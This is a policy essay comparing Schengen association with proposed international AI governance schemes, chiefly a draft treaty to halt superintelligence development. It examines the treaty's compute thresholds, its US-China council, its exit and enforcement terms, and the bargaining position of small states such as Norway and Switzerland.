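*International governance of civilian AI* (Trager et al., 2023) proposes that states set up an International AI Organization to certify jurisdictions rather than companies. In Norway, for example, its inspectors would check whether the country's laws and regulators keep AI developers under proper control, and would leave those regulators to judge each developer.

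A state would earn certification by meeting international standards of oversight. If it failed, certified states could ban imports of goods whose supply chains involve AI from that state and stop selling it specialised chips. Under the proposal, imposing these bans could itself be a condition of certification. Norway would then have to act against an uncertified neighbour to keep its own certificate, much as it must guard Schengen's outer border on behalf of the other members.

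The import ban has become harder to design since 2023 because so many companies now use AI to write software, design products or answer customers that almost any export might count as involving it. Without a much narrower definition, certified states would be blocking most trade with a country over its AI regulator.

The proposal borrows from existing bodies that differ in who writes the standards. Nearly every state belongs to the International Civil Aviation Organization, where a council elected by the members adopts safety standards by a two-thirds vote. The Financial Action Task Force's roughly 40 members write rules against money laundering that some 200 jurisdictions have promised to follow. Liechtenstein is not a member of the task force, so an AI body modeled on it could easily leave Liechtenstein in the same position as Schengen does.

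The task force also shows that certification can be more than a political favour. In October 2019 it put Iceland, one of its own members, on its public list of countries with weak controls. Iceland had specific failings to fix, and it came off the list a year later after correcting them. Switzerland, by contrast, could only guess why BIS had left it off the favoured list.

### An export rule compared with a treaty

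Like the Schengen admission test, both proposals would require a state to show that its controls work before it got the benefit. They would also require checks afterwards. The Diffusion Rule contained no comparable test for the favoured class. An applicant to Schengen knows what the inspectors will examine, though any existing member can still block its admission. Under a chip regime, far fewer governments might have to agree, which would make admission quicker but leave the applicant more dependent on each of them.

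The main objection to relying on chip access is that one government can change its export rules with little notice. The United States put 18 allies in a favoured class in January 2025 and abandoned the scheme in May. The US Bureau of Industry and Security had allowed about a month to complete delivery of goods already in transit when the rule began to apply. By contrast, if Norway refused a Schengen measure, it would have about six months before its association ended. A company planning a data centre needs at least that much certainty, since construction takes years.

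Defenders of export controls can reply that flexibility also helps the buyer. The US lifted Switzerland's cap within four months, whereas a treaty might have kept it in place for a decade. But Switzerland depended on a change in US policy and would have had no remedy if the US had reimposed the cap.

Turning the controls into a treaty would only partly solve this. The Secure Chips Agreement, as Belfield outlines it, would forbid exporters to supply states that fail the test but would not require them to supply states that pass. The United States could honour the agreement and still refuse to sell chips to Norway because of an unrelated dispute. Importers would need a promise of supply, with a notice period and reasons for any refusal, to have protection comparable to that of the 1999 agreement. Article IV of the nuclear treaty makes a similar promise, committing the parties to the fullest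 possible exchange of equipment for peaceful nuclear energy. Developing countries have complained for decades that the suppliers decide for themselves how much exchange this requires.

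## A draft treaty governed by the United States and China

In November 2025, four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit that regards advanced AI as a threat to human survival, published a draft treaty. It would come close to promising chip importers a supply, because sales of AI chips between member states would carry a "presumption of approval". In return, members would accept limits on AI that initially only the United States and China could change.

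In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted 15 treaty articles, with a commentary on each. They concede that governments don't yet have the political will for such a treaty and that many of the numbers in the draft are guesses. The draft is still the most detailed published account of how a frontier AI agreement might treat states without a vote.

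### Limits on training, chips and research

The treaty is meant to stop anyone from building artificial superintelligence (ASI), which it defines as AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity. Scher and colleagues think developers are not on course to make such a system safe. They want a halt until researchers have solved the problem, which could take decades. People could keep using existing models.

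The rules for new training depend on the size of the run.

- Above 10^24 FLOP, training is banned.
- Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, it needs approval and supervision, and developers may use only techniques on an approved list.
- Below 10^22 FLOP, it is free.
- Further training of a model that existed before the treaty is banned above 10^23 FLOP.

The ban starts at 10^24 FLOP of training compute, a tenth of the EU's threshold for extra duties. Between 50 and 100 models had already passed that level by mid-2025. Scher and colleagues set the limit below the point where they expect danger, to allow for improvements in training methods.

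Any group of AI chips with more capacity than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be at a declared site under continuous monitoring. This rule would make it hard to break the training ban in secret. Sixteen H100s running at half their top speed in a low-precision format perform about 1.6 × 10^16 operations per second.

10^22 ÷ (1.6 × 10^16) ≈ 630,000 seconds, or about 7.3 days

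Someone with an undeclared cluster could therefore reach the supervised range in a week, but would need two years to reach 10^24.

Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls to a third every year. If that continued for two years, a run of 10^24 FLOP would achieve what had previously taken 9 × 10^24. The treaty would therefore also restrict research into better training methods and more efficient chips, and forbid teaching or publishing any research it prohibits. Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, would remain unrestricted.

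### An Executive Council of two

An Executive Council would govern the treaty, with the United States and China as its initial members. It would set policy and the budget, approve inspections of suspected sites, and appoint the Director-General of a technical body that would handle daily operations. The Council would need consensus for any positive decision, and either member could veto the technical body's decisions. The two could later admit other states, probably ones with a lot of power or particular leverage over AI development.

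The technical body proposes changes to the thresholds. If waiting would create a security risk, the Director-General can immediately change the training limits, the size of permitted chip clusters or the boundaries of restricted research. The change lapses after 30 days unless the Council approves it. A Zurich laboratory's planned training run could therefore become illegal overnight and legal again a month later, without anyone consulting the Swiss government.

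The United States and China would also have powers that no other member has. Before a run in the supervised range can start, an American and a Chinese inspector must be at the site and approve it in writing. The technical body must have access to all the training code and data. The two countries could interview AI researchers in other member states and place auditors in high-risk organisations. They would receive everything the technical body learns.

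Other members would have several ways to be heard.

- The Council may invite selected states to its debates and give them the sensitive information they need to take part.
- Every member has a representative in the division that decides which research to restrict.
- Any member can complain about another's conduct or request an inspection.
- Any member can recommend an amendment. The Council has to consider it but need not adopt it.
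- Every three years all members may attend a conference that reviews how the treaty is working.

The seat in the research division is probably the most valuable of these, because a small state would have it by right while the rules were still open to change. The draft doesn't specify how the division would make decisions, which either Council member could veto. A non-voting party would need an invitation to discuss training limits and chips, whereas Norway has a standing right to discuss every Schengen proposal.

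The right to request inspections is weaker than in the Chemical Weapons Convention, on which Scher and colleagues modelled it. The Convention lets an inspection go ahead unless three-quarters of a 41-member council vote to stop it, while the draft treaty requires both the United States and China to agree. If Norway suspected a secret data centre in China, China could refuse the inspection. Norway could help choose the inspectors who came to a Norwegian site, but it could not refuse to let them in.

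Non-voting parties would at least not have to pay for the institutions, because Council members would fund the whole regular budget. Every state would still pay to move and guard its own chips.

Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips, but even that would not guarantee it a seat, because China regards it as Chinese territory and would be very unlikely to accept it as a member. Scher and colleagues suggest that Taiwan declare itself bound by the treaty without joining, as it has done with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and open its sites to inspectors.

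### Amendments that need only the Council's agreement

Under Article XIV, the Council sends a proposed amendment to all members with an explanation, and the amendment takes effect once the Council reaches consensus. There is no period for objections and no ratification by national parliaments. An associated state in Schengen must still accept or reject each new measure, though rejecting one may end its association. Under this draft, an amendment could change Switzerland's obligations without its agreement.

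Scher and colleagues write in their commentary that such revisions face a high bar and require "substantial support from the parties", but the article itself requires the support of only two parties.

Article 40 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties of 1969 sets the default rule for amending treaties that don't have their own. Every party must be notified of a proposed amendment and may take part in negotiating it. The amendment binds only the states that accept it, while the others continue under the old text. Suppose an AI treaty had 100 members and 98 agreed to lower the training limit from 10^24 to 10^23 FLOP. If Norway and Switzerland declined, they would still be bound only by the old limit.

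Article 40 applies "unless the treaty otherwise provides", so the draft's method is lawful, and a state would consent to it by joining. Article 40's default would also work badly here, because developers could move their training to whichever country had kept the old limit, so such a treaty probably needs a way to bind a reluctant minority.

But it could do so without leaving the decision to two governments. Amendments to the United Nations Charter bind all members once two-thirds of them, including the five permanent members of the Security Council, have ratified. A similar rule for AI would preserve the American and Chinese vetoes, but the two countries would have to persuade most other members before changing the treaty. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, from which the draft takes much of its design, gives members more protection. An amendment needs a majority that includes every nuclear-weapon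 state in the treaty, and it binds only the states that ratify it.

### Reasons for so small a council

Scher and colleagues argue that decision-making should reflect where power over AI lies. They estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but others did not, the next country might take a couple of years to catch up. The treaty therefore needs both countries and must suit their interests. They also argue that a treaty is easier to adapt if few states have to agree on changes, which matters because AI develops quickly. They leave the final membership to the negotiations, since other powerful states might refuse to join without a seat.

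The balance of power is a good reason to give the United States and China each a veto, but a weaker reason to deny other states a vote. Even with a vote, Japan or Switzerland could not force anything on either country while it held a veto.

Speed is a better argument, but it applies mainly to the thresholds, which the Director-General can already change overnight. Amendments to the treaty are less urgent, and Scher and colleagues want a careful review process for them. A council of two could also be slow. If Washington and Beijing were in a dispute over Taiwan, they could block every lasting change until the dispute ended, and other members could not break the deadlock.

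A small state might still prefer this treaty to none. The Swiss would die in a global catastrophe like everyone else, and if the risk is as high as Scher and colleagues believe, lacking a vote matters little by comparison. But Switzerland would also be accepting the Council's later judgments about how large the risk still was and when to end the halt.

### Apertus above the limit

Switzerland's public language model, Apertus, is below the EU's threshold but would exceed the draft treaty's. Training its larger model took an estimated 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, more than six times the treaty's limit. *Apertus* (2025), the first version's technical report, gives a slightly higher figure of 6.74 × 10^24. To stay within the limit, the team would have had to stop after about 2.4 trillion of the 15 trillion training tokens.

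*Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes the project's next release, which trains the existing models further so that they can also understand images and sound. Under the draft, this would count as further training of models that predate the treaty, so the lower limit of 10^23 would apply. The rule of six operations per parameter per token gives these estimates for each model's main training.

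| Training run | Parameters | Tokens | Estimated FLOP | Limit | Result under the draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 70B, 2025 | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10^24 | 10^24 | Banned |
| Apertus 8B, 2025 | 8 billion | 15 trillion | 7.2 × 10^23 | 10^24 | Allowed with approval |
| Apertus 1.5 70B update, 2026 | 70 billion | 2 trillion | 8.4 × 10^23 | 10^23 | Banned |
| Apertus 1.5 8B update, 2026 | 8 billion | 4 trillion | 1.9 × 10^23 | 10^23 | Banned |

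The only permissible run would have needed an American and a Chinese signature, and the inspectors would have had to check its techniques against the approved list. *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (Coles, Schuppli and colleagues, 2026) describes a choice that might have caused difficulty. The Apertus team chose an unusual activation function, a mathematical step inside the network, and engineers had to write special software to run it. The team could not have used the function in a supervised run until the technical body had put it on the list.

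Apertus is an odd target for a treaty against superintelligence. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that fully open models still trail their competitors, and that the main defence against misuse of Apertus is its limited ability. Scher and colleagues would reply that nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it, so a treaty has to limit something measurable.

That is a reasonable defence of a cautious limit, but the limit would burden some countries more than others. People could still use the far stronger models that American and Chinese companies had trained before the treaty, while Switzerland could no longer build anything to compete with them. It could keep Apertus 1.5 and ask the technical body for an exemption for the next version. Either Council member could veto the exemption, and both are home to companies that would gain from a veto.

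### Alps and the 16-chip threshold

The Apertus team trained its models on Alps, the Swiss national supercomputer. Its 10,752 main chips are Nvidia GH200s, in 2,688 nodes of four, according to Coles and colleagues. *Boosting Earth System Model Outputs And Saving PetaBytes in their Storage* (2024) notes that each GH200 contains one H100 processor. Each GH200 therefore counts as one H100-equivalent.

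10,752 ÷ 16 = 672

Alps is 672 times the size of the largest cluster that a state could leave unsupervised. Even four of its nodes would exceed the limit. They have exactly 16 GH200 chips, but the draft also limits total memory to that of 16 H100s, or 1,280 gigabytes, and 16 GH200s have 1,536. Switzerland could therefore keep at most three of the 2,688 nodes without reporting them.

Alps could probably stay where it is, under Swiss ownership, with inspectors or cameras monitoring how researchers use it. But the technical body could restrict the speed of the connections between its chips, because large training runs need fast ones. That could also slow down scientific simulations, including the weather and climate models that Alps runs. The draft allows different treatment for different sites, so the technical body, overseen by the Council, might well grant the weather forecasters an exception.

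### Leaving without escaping the ban

A member may withdraw if it decides that extraordinary events related to the treaty's subject have jeopardised its supreme interests. Suppose Switzerland withdrew because it wanted to train a successor to Apertus.

1. It gives the technical body 12 months' notice.
2. During those months it must hand over its covered chip clusters to a place the Council approves, or disable them permanently, under supervision. At the draft's price of $500,000 for 16 chips, those in Alps alone would be worth about $336 million. Swiss companies with more than 16 H100-equivalents in one cluster would lose theirs as well.
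3. After it leaves, members must presume that any request to sell it AI chips or the equipment to make them should be refused.
4. It remains exposed to action under Article XII if there is credible evidence that it is trying to build superintelligence.

Article XII provides for trade restrictions, frozen assets, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. If these fail, or in an emergency, a member may take "Protective Actions", which include sabotage by cyberattack, the seizure of chips and military strikes on AI hardware. These must be necessary, proportionate and a last resort. The attacker must state publicly what would make it stop, and may not annex territory or try to change the government.

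This is relevant to Switzerland because the draft counts any unauthorised training above the limits as an attempt to create superintelligence, whatever the developer intended. A new Apertus language model trained with 6 × 10^24 FLOP would therefore qualify. It is hard to imagine anyone bombing Lugano, where the Alps supercomputer stands, over such a model, but the threat of sanctions would probably be enough to stop the project.

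Under Article 70 of the Vienna Convention, a state that leaves a treaty normally no longer has to comply with it. If Switzerland left this treaty, it would escape the inspections, which would mostly cover equipment it no longer had, but not the central prohibition. It could still rent computing power in member states or use their AI services, unless members also cut off that access, which Scher and colleagues mention as a further option.

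Under Article XII, the prohibition would also apply to states that had never joined, so leaving would account for only part of a departing state's burden. Even if Switzerland had never joined, it would face a chip embargo and possible attack for training a large model. If it joined and then left, it would also lose the chips it already had.

### Arguments over the exit clause

Scher and colleagues defend these terms mainly by arguing that if superintelligence built anywhere would threaten everyone, a right to leave the treaty and build it would defeat the treaty's purpose. One state's departure could also start a race among the others. They consider ordinary penalties insufficient because North Korea left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and continued its weapons programme despite UN sanctions. They also think that stating the consequences openly improves deterrence and allows the treaty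 to set limits on the use of force.

The training time of Apertus supports the part about removing chips. Coles and colleagues report that the largest model took roughly three months to train. At that pace, the run would have passed 10^24 FLOP after about two weeks. A state that left with its supercomputer intact could break the limit before other governments had agreed on a response.

The legal case for military action is much weaker. Scher and colleagues invoke the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, which applies "if an armed attack occurs". Some governments argue that a state may also strike before an imminent attack, but a training run in Lugano is not an armed attack in any ordinary sense. A treaty also cannot take away the rights of states that never signed it. Scher and colleagues cite the sanctions on North Korea as a precedent for acting against a state that has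 left, but the Security Council imposed those under the UN Charter, to which North Korea still belonged. They are therefore poor evidence that treaty members can authorise force among themselves.

Another problem is that a member can act on its own reading of the evidence, and the Council reviews the action only afterwards. In 2003 the United States and its allies invaded Iraq over weapons programmes that turned out not to exist. Governments could make a similar mistake about a data centre, because the same chips can forecast the weather or train a model. The review offers little protection if an American or Chinese action was wrong, because the Council decides by consensus and either country could block a finding against itself. Other members would also have promised not to retaliate if the action met the treaty's requirements.

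The exit rules formally bind the United States and China too. But both have nuclear weapons, so nobody could force either to ship its chips abroad or risk bombing its data centres. Switzerland would be subject to the whole clause, whereas the two states that wrote the rules would mainly risk each other's disapproval.

How much this matters depends on the size of the risk. Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10% chance of human extinction would justify their plan, and at that level letting states leave freely looks reckless. Someone who thought the chance was one in a million would find it absurd to threaten a neutral country over a public research model. As the evidence changed, a non-voting party could recommend gentler terms but would have no vote with which to press for them.

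### Finke's survey of earlier treaties

Most proposals for limiting AI concentrate on the restrictions and barely cover how they would end. Finke (2026) examined that question in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* by comparing the exit terms of earlier treaties on weapons and the environment. None of the treaties surveyed includes conditions for ending once it has achieved its purpose. Their exit terms mainly cover what happens when one state wants to leave.

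| Treaty | Notice required | States that have used the clause |
|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | Two years | Japan |
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | Three months | North Korea |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Three months | None |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, 1972 | Six months | United States |
| Ozone treaties, 1985 and 1987 | One year, after the first four years | None |
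| Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty, 1991 | Six months | None |
| Paris Agreement, 2015 | One year, after the first three years | United States, twice |
| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, 2017 | One year | None |

(Finke gives six months for the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but Article X of that treaty requires three.)

Twelve months' notice is therefore fairly long but not unusual. The duty to surrender equipment is unusual, and Scher and colleagues concede that it goes beyond what they readily found in earlier withdrawal clauses. The closest parallel in Finke's survey is the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons, under which a state at war when its withdrawal is due to take effect remains bound until the war ends.

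The survey also shows that states seldom use these clauses, though some of the exceptions were important. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 to build defences that the treaty prohibited. Many governments still don't recognise North Korea's withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. A requirement to cite "extraordinary events" evidently doesn't stop a determined state, but it does give other states a stated reason to dispute.

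### A five-year term and four months' notice

Finke proposes a five-year agreement. During that time, a new organisation would work out the conditions under which governments could safely raise the limit on training. These conditions would have to cover AI systems that escape human control, catastrophic misuse and severe damage to society. If the parties could not agree on the conditions after five years, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. A state could withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice.

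The four months are based on a scenario in which a country outside the agreement obtains enough chips to train a model at the limit and starts to build a data centre for them. Members need to be able to leave in time to stay ahead of that country, and the fastest construction of a frontier data centre that Finke found took about four months. The period is also fairly short for a treaty, at the 28th percentile of 86 agreements in an earlier study.

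Finke is less lenient about withdrawal than the short notice suggests, and would leave out the withdrawal clause altogether if no outsider could realistically develop frontier AI. But Finke warns that a state is more likely to violate an agreement that leaves it too little sovereignty, especially if other members cannot switch off its chips. Governments may change their minds about AI quickly, so they will probably want the treaty to include a way out before they sign it.

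This warning applies less well to the draft by Scher and colleagues. Switzerland could not avoid their ban by refusing to join, so a harsh exit clause gives it less reason to stay out than in an ordinary treaty. Scher and colleagues also suggest that the coalition could use economic sanctions to bring in reluctant states. Sanctions might produce more signatures, but a government that signs to avoid them has not consented in the way that Norway consented to Schengen.

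Finke's model would treat Norway differently from Switzerland. Finke assumes that China and the members of NATO sign, so Norway would take part in the decision after five years. Switzerland would start outside, although Finke expects members to press other states to join. If unanimity proves too difficult, Finke also allows for a variation in which only some signatories have to agree on the next phase, which would make the rest non-voting parties again.

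The two proposals differ most clearly on how long the limits should last. Scher and colleagues think a five-year pause might reduce the risk considerably but might also be too short, because nobody knows how hard it is to make superintelligence safe. Finke admits that a fixed end date has another weakness, since developers who expected the limits to lapse could spend the last years preparing to resume.

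Finke's notice period is also too short for some departing states. Switzerland already has the Alps supercomputer, and if it could keep the machine, it could exceed a limit of 10^24 FLOP within about two weeks of leaving. Other members would have good reason to ask for more notice, or for some control over existing chips.

A state could reasonably accept having no vote in exchange for an expiry date. The limits in the draft by Scher and colleagues continue until the United States and China agree to lift them. If the agreement instead expired after five years, the two countries would have to ask for more time.

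## What carries over from Schengen and what does not

The Schengen associates' agreements run indefinitely, so an expiry date would give states without a vote a protection that the associates lack. In most other respects, the associates are better protected than states would be under the three AI arrangements. The table compares Schengen with the EU's AI Act (as it would apply in Norway through the EEA agreement), the American Diffusion Rule of 2025, and the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues.

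| | Schengen association | AI Act through the EEA | Diffusion Rule | Draft AI treaty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | EU governments and Parliament, by majority | The same, but adding the law to the EEA agreement takes consensus | One US government department | The United States and China, by consensus |
| Admission | Inspection, then a unanimous vote | Agreement of all existing parties | American choice, with no published test for the favoured class | Open to nearly all states, which must register their chip clusters within 120 days |
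| Say without a vote | From the drafting stage, by right | Expert advice during drafting | Public comments after the rule took effect | One division by right, other debates by invitation |
| Refusing a rule | The whole association ends unless the parties find a solution | The affected part is suspended unless they find one | No right to refuse | No right to refuse; possible loss of chips, sanctions or force |
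| Leaving | Six months' notice | Twelve months' notice | Nothing to leave | Twelve months' notice and surrender of chip clusters |

Schengen is hard to enter because a member with careless border checks harms the others, so they inspect each state before admitting it. Leaving is fairly easy. The draft treaty is easy to enter and very hard to leave, because under a ban on training the most dangerous state is one outside the treaty, and the founders want every state to join and stay. The Schengen admission test is therefore of limited use for a ban. It would suit a chip-supply scheme like Belfield's better, because a careless member could leak chips to others.

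Norway would also have to persuade a different number of governments. In the EU it can seek allies among about 25 governments, but one ally can't stop a rule, and three weren't enough to stop the firearms directive. In a council of the United States and China that decides by consensus, Norway could block a lasting change by persuading Washington alone. An exception would be harder to get. The special clause for Swiss soldiers needed only a majority of EU governments, whereas either member of the council could veto a similar clause for Apertus.

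### One rule change in two systems

Suppose the EU adopts a new Schengen measure on the same day that the AI treaty's Director-General lowers the training limit from 10^24 to 10^23 FLOP, citing a security risk. Norway objects to both. The Schengen deadlines below come from the 1999 agreement that the Council of the European Union concluded, and the AI deadlines come from the draft treaty.

| Day | Schengen measure | Training limit |
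|---|---|---|
| 0 | The EU adopts the measure and notifies Norway | The new limit binds Norway at once |
| 1 | Norway considers its answer | Another member complains about a training run in Norway |
| 6 | Norway considers its answer | Norway's deadline for explaining the run |
| 30 | Norway refuses | The change lapses unless the Council has approved it |
| 120 | The 90 days of talks end without a solution | The approved limit still applies |
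| About 210 | The association ends | The approved limit still applies |
| 395 | | Norway's withdrawal takes effect, if it gave notice on day 30 |

Nobody asks Norway whether it accepts the new training limit. If the United States and China agreed on an inspection, Norway would have 24 hours to open the site, so inspectors could be inside a Norwegian data centre within the first week. Under the Schengen timetable, the government would still have three weeks to reply at that point.

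If Norway refuses a new Schengen measure, the measure never binds it, and the old rules continue for seven months while ministers look for a solution. Under the AI treaty, Norway would have to obey the new limit throughout its notice period, and the ban would still apply to it afterwards.

Seven months is too long for an emergency. At the pace of the Apertus project, the Swiss supercomputer Alps could complete about 15 runs of 10^24 FLOP in those 210 days. Training methods could also improve. If the computation needed for a given ability fell to a third every year, an estimate Scher and colleagues cite, a run at the old limit on day 210 would match a run nearly twice as large on day 0.

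3^(210/365) ≈ 1.9

But Norway's duty under Schengen to apply a measure provisionally while its parliament decides partly solves this problem. An AI treaty could make every urgent limit binding at once, then give members 30 days to accept or reject it as a lasting rule. A state that rejected the limit would still have to follow it during the talks. This would delay some of that state's research but add little danger for anyone else.

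An acceptance step would be much less useful if the Council wanted to raise a limit. Norway could keep the old limit at home, but it would still face the risks from models trained elsewhere under the new one. A state that fears the halt will end too early needs a say in the decision itself.

### How the option of leaving gives a state influence

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman argued that unhappy members of an organisation can leave, which he called exit, or try to change it from within, which he called voice. Easy exit can weaken voice, because people who can leave may not bother to complain. But leaders also have more reason to listen to members who might leave.

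A state bound by other states' rules accepts any rule that hurts it less than leaving would. The states that make the rules grant it a concession only if it would otherwise leave and its departure would hurt them more than the concession.

In this example with invented numbers, a new rule would leave a small state 70 points worse off. An exception would remove most of that loss and leave the rule-makers 5 points worse off.

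| Type of state | Cost to it of leaving | Cost to the others if it leaves | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Useful member, moderate exit cost | 60 | 20 | It would leave, so the others grant the exception |
| Member nobody needs, moderate exit cost | 60 | 2 | It would leave, and the others let it go |
| Useful member, high exit cost | 100 | 20 | It would stay, so the others grant nothing |

If the useful member left, the others would lose 20, whether the member itself lost 60 or 100. It gets the exception if it would lose 60 by leaving but not if it would lose 100, because everyone then knows that it will stay. A penalty for leaving can therefore weaken a state's influence even if nobody ever imposes it.

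The Swiss clause in the firearms directive fits this logic, since losing Switzerland would have hurt the EU more than the exception did.

Slapin (2007), in *Exit Costs, Veto Rights, and Integration*, analysed a similar model, in which a state has to accept the terms the others like best if its exit would hurt it badly but hurt them little. British dealings with the European Communities show how much bargaining power can vary. In 1974 Harold Wilson threatened to leave, and after talks he declared that he had won significant concessions. In the 1980s Margaret Thatcher accepted majority voting on the single market when France and Germany threatened to go ahead without Britain. Slapin (2009), in *Exit, Voice, and Cooperation*, treats such threats of exclusion as a separate source of bargaining power. Thatcher did better on the budget, where she could veto other business until she got a rebate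 of about two-thirds.

### What a state can hold that others need

A state that would lose a lot by leaving the treaty can still have influence if it controls something the others can't replace. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines used to produce the most advanced chips. Other members could hardly impose sanctions on the Netherlands without risking their own supply of machines and spare parts, so a nominal penalty of 50 points might amount to only 10 in practice. The Dutch government could also delay deliveries without leaving the treaty.

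This leverage would be greatest before the Netherlands signed. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, every sale of AI chip-making equipment, even between members, would need American and Chinese approval, and a departing state would have to hand over or disable the equipment on its territory. The Dutch would therefore do well to negotiate their seat and exceptions before signing, as Switzerland did with its tax exception in Schengen.

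Norway has no company like ASML, but it has plenty of hydropower. Scher and colleagues mention the possibility of moving important AI infrastructure to third countries, where others could confiscate or destroy it if its owner left the treaty. If Norway hosted American and Chinese data centres on those terms, both countries would have a reason to keep Norway satisfied.

A state may also gain influence from what it could do after leaving. Daßler, Heinkelmann-Wild and Huysmans, in *Insuring the weak*, include this in their model of how weak states bargain. In plain words, their condition is:

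highest cost a state will accept = benefits of membership + penalty for leaving − gain from breaking free

A state that gains 50 points from membership and would face a 10-point penalty for leaving will accept a rule that means a loss of up to 60 points. If leaving would let it train a model worth 20 points that members may not build, it will accept a loss of only up to 40, so the rule-makers have to treat it better.

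Under the draft's exit terms, Switzerland would gain very little by leaving, so threatening to leave would give it little leverage, even though it already has a supercomputer.

### Why a weak state might sign anyway

In the same model, small states have a reason to be careful about signing. Suppose again that membership brings a state 50 points and that the penalty for leaving is 10. If the state has neither a veto nor a free right to leave, the rule-makers can later impose burdens of up to 60 points, which leaves it 10 points worse off than if it had never joined. If the penalty is 50, it could end up 50 points worse off. With a free right to leave, it could always return to zero by leaving. Daßler and colleagues therefore expect weak states to insist on either a veto or an exit right, unless a strong temptation to break free already protects them.

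The founding treaties of international organisations fit this expectation. *How legal safeguards stabilise power relations in international organisations* reports that exit clauses appear in 41% of treaties that require unanimity, 57% of those with equal votes and majority rule, and 77% of those that give some members more votes than others. It also quotes an adviser to the US State Department on the design of the International Monetary Fund in 1944, who thought that small nations' right to withdraw "acts as a brake" on the large ones.

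*Insuring the Weak* (Daßler, Heinkelmann-Wild and Huysmans, 2024) concludes that veto and exit rights are substitutes. Its figures show only a correlation, because founders settle the voting and exit rules together. Still, they suggest that the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues is unusual in offering most members neither a veto nor a free exit.

Norway has never refused a Schengen measure, but the model suggests that its right to leave may still influence the rules. Rule-makers who know how much a state will accept can stay within that limit, so the state never has to make a threat.

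A state might nevertheless sign a treaty that makes it worse off, and *Ruling the World* (Gruber 2000) offers an explanation. Powerful states can sometimes go ahead without the others, which removes the status quo the others preferred. The others then join because staying out is now worse than joining, even though they would have most liked the new institution not to exist.

In the 1990s, Sweden's decision to join Schengen left Norway to choose between association and a guarded border, although Sweden had made no threat.

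The draft AI treaty's chip embargo and ban on training by outsiders are intended to prevent states that don't sign from carrying on as before. If these measures would leave a state worse off than it was before the treaty, it would lose nothing by signing, even if the treaty's terms might leave it just as badly off. Its signature would therefore be poor evidence that the terms were fair.

Small states have sometimes avoided this position by turning to a rival power. Rosecrance's *Has Realism Become Cost-Benefit Analysis?* praises Gruber's insight into why states join institutions but disputes his account of why they have become less inclined to balance against the strong. On AI, small states can still work with both camps, as Kazakhstan has by joining WAICO and Pax Silica. If Washington and Beijing ran a treaty together, Kazakhstan would have no comparable power left to turn to.

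### Whether leaving an AI agreement would cost more than leaving Schengen

Whether leaving an AI agreement would hurt a state more than leaving Schengen depends on how many advanced chips the state has and on whether the members have agreed to ban something or to share something.

Under a ban like the one in the draft, Switzerland would have to hand over the chips in the Alps supercomputer, worth about $336 million at the draft's prices. If Swiss companies had another 50,000 H100-equivalents, the most the old American cap allowed the country to import over three years, those would be worth about $1.6 billion.

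50,000 ÷ 16 × $500,000 ≈ $1.6 billion

Ecoplan's middle estimate was that leaving Schengen would cost Switzerland 4.7 billion francs a year. If so, the hardware alone would not make leaving the AI treaty more expensive than leaving Schengen, but it easily could if Ecoplan's low estimate of 50 million francs a year is right.

The larger loss would come from being unable to replace the chips, and it would grow as Swiss hospitals, banks and manufacturers came to rely on AI. If members also cut Switzerland off from rented computing power and AI services, leaving the agreement would probably hurt it far more than closed borders would. If they didn't, either could be worse.

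Liechtenstein probably has few large chip clusters, if any, so it would have little to surrender. It could leave the ban with little loss as long as it could still use foreign AI services, whereas leaving Schengen could lead to guards on its border with Switzerland. The common assumption is therefore likely to be wrong for Liechtenstein. Being able to leave easily wouldn't give it much influence, though, because the other members would hardly notice its absence.

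An agreement that shared benefits would reverse the positions of Switzerland and Liechtenstein. Scher and colleagues suggest pooling resources early so that countries could benefit from AI without running complete programmes of their own. Switzerland could leave such a pool and carry on with its Alps supercomputer. If Liechtenstein had come to depend on the pool for all its computing power, it would lose nearly all of it at once. A state with few chips could thus be in its weakest bargaining position in the kind of agreement that looks most generous to it. It should ask for a long notice period before the others may stop its supply.

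The threat of force has no equivalent in Schengen. It matters little to a state with no plans for large training runs, but it could outweigh every other drawback for a state that does plan them.

### Objections to using Schengen as a model

A single violation could defeat a ban on superintelligence, whereas Schengen routinely survives mistakes. If a consulate issues a visa carelessly, the harm to other states is limited and they can correct it later. Scher and colleagues write that the creation of superintelligence by anyone "cannot be allowed to happen even once". If they are right, a procedure that lets a state refuse a limit and ignore it for seven months would be reckless.

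That is a strong argument for making limits bind everyone immediately, but not for excluding members from the discussion, because enforcement depends on their help. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services can probably find data centres with around 10,000 H100-equivalents, but clusters of fewer than 100 may be quite difficult to find. To find those, the treaty would rely heavily on national police, sales records and whistleblowers, and a government that resented the treaty would be unlikely to search hard.

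The United States and China also trust each other much less than EU governments do. EU members had shared a court and a parliament for decades before Norwegian ministers joined their discussions. Washington and Beijing would each suspect the other of hiding chips, and each might see additional participants as supporters of its rival. Beijing could easily assume that Norway, a NATO member, would speak for the United States.

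Rivals have nevertheless verified agreements before. The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty of 1991 led to hundreds of on-site inspections in its first few years. Distrust can also make third countries useful. Under the draft, both the inspected state and the state that requested the inspection must approve the inspectors, and they may agree more easily on Swiss experts than on American or Chinese ones. If Swiss experts inspected data centres, both powers would have a reason to listen to Switzerland, even though it would still have no vote.

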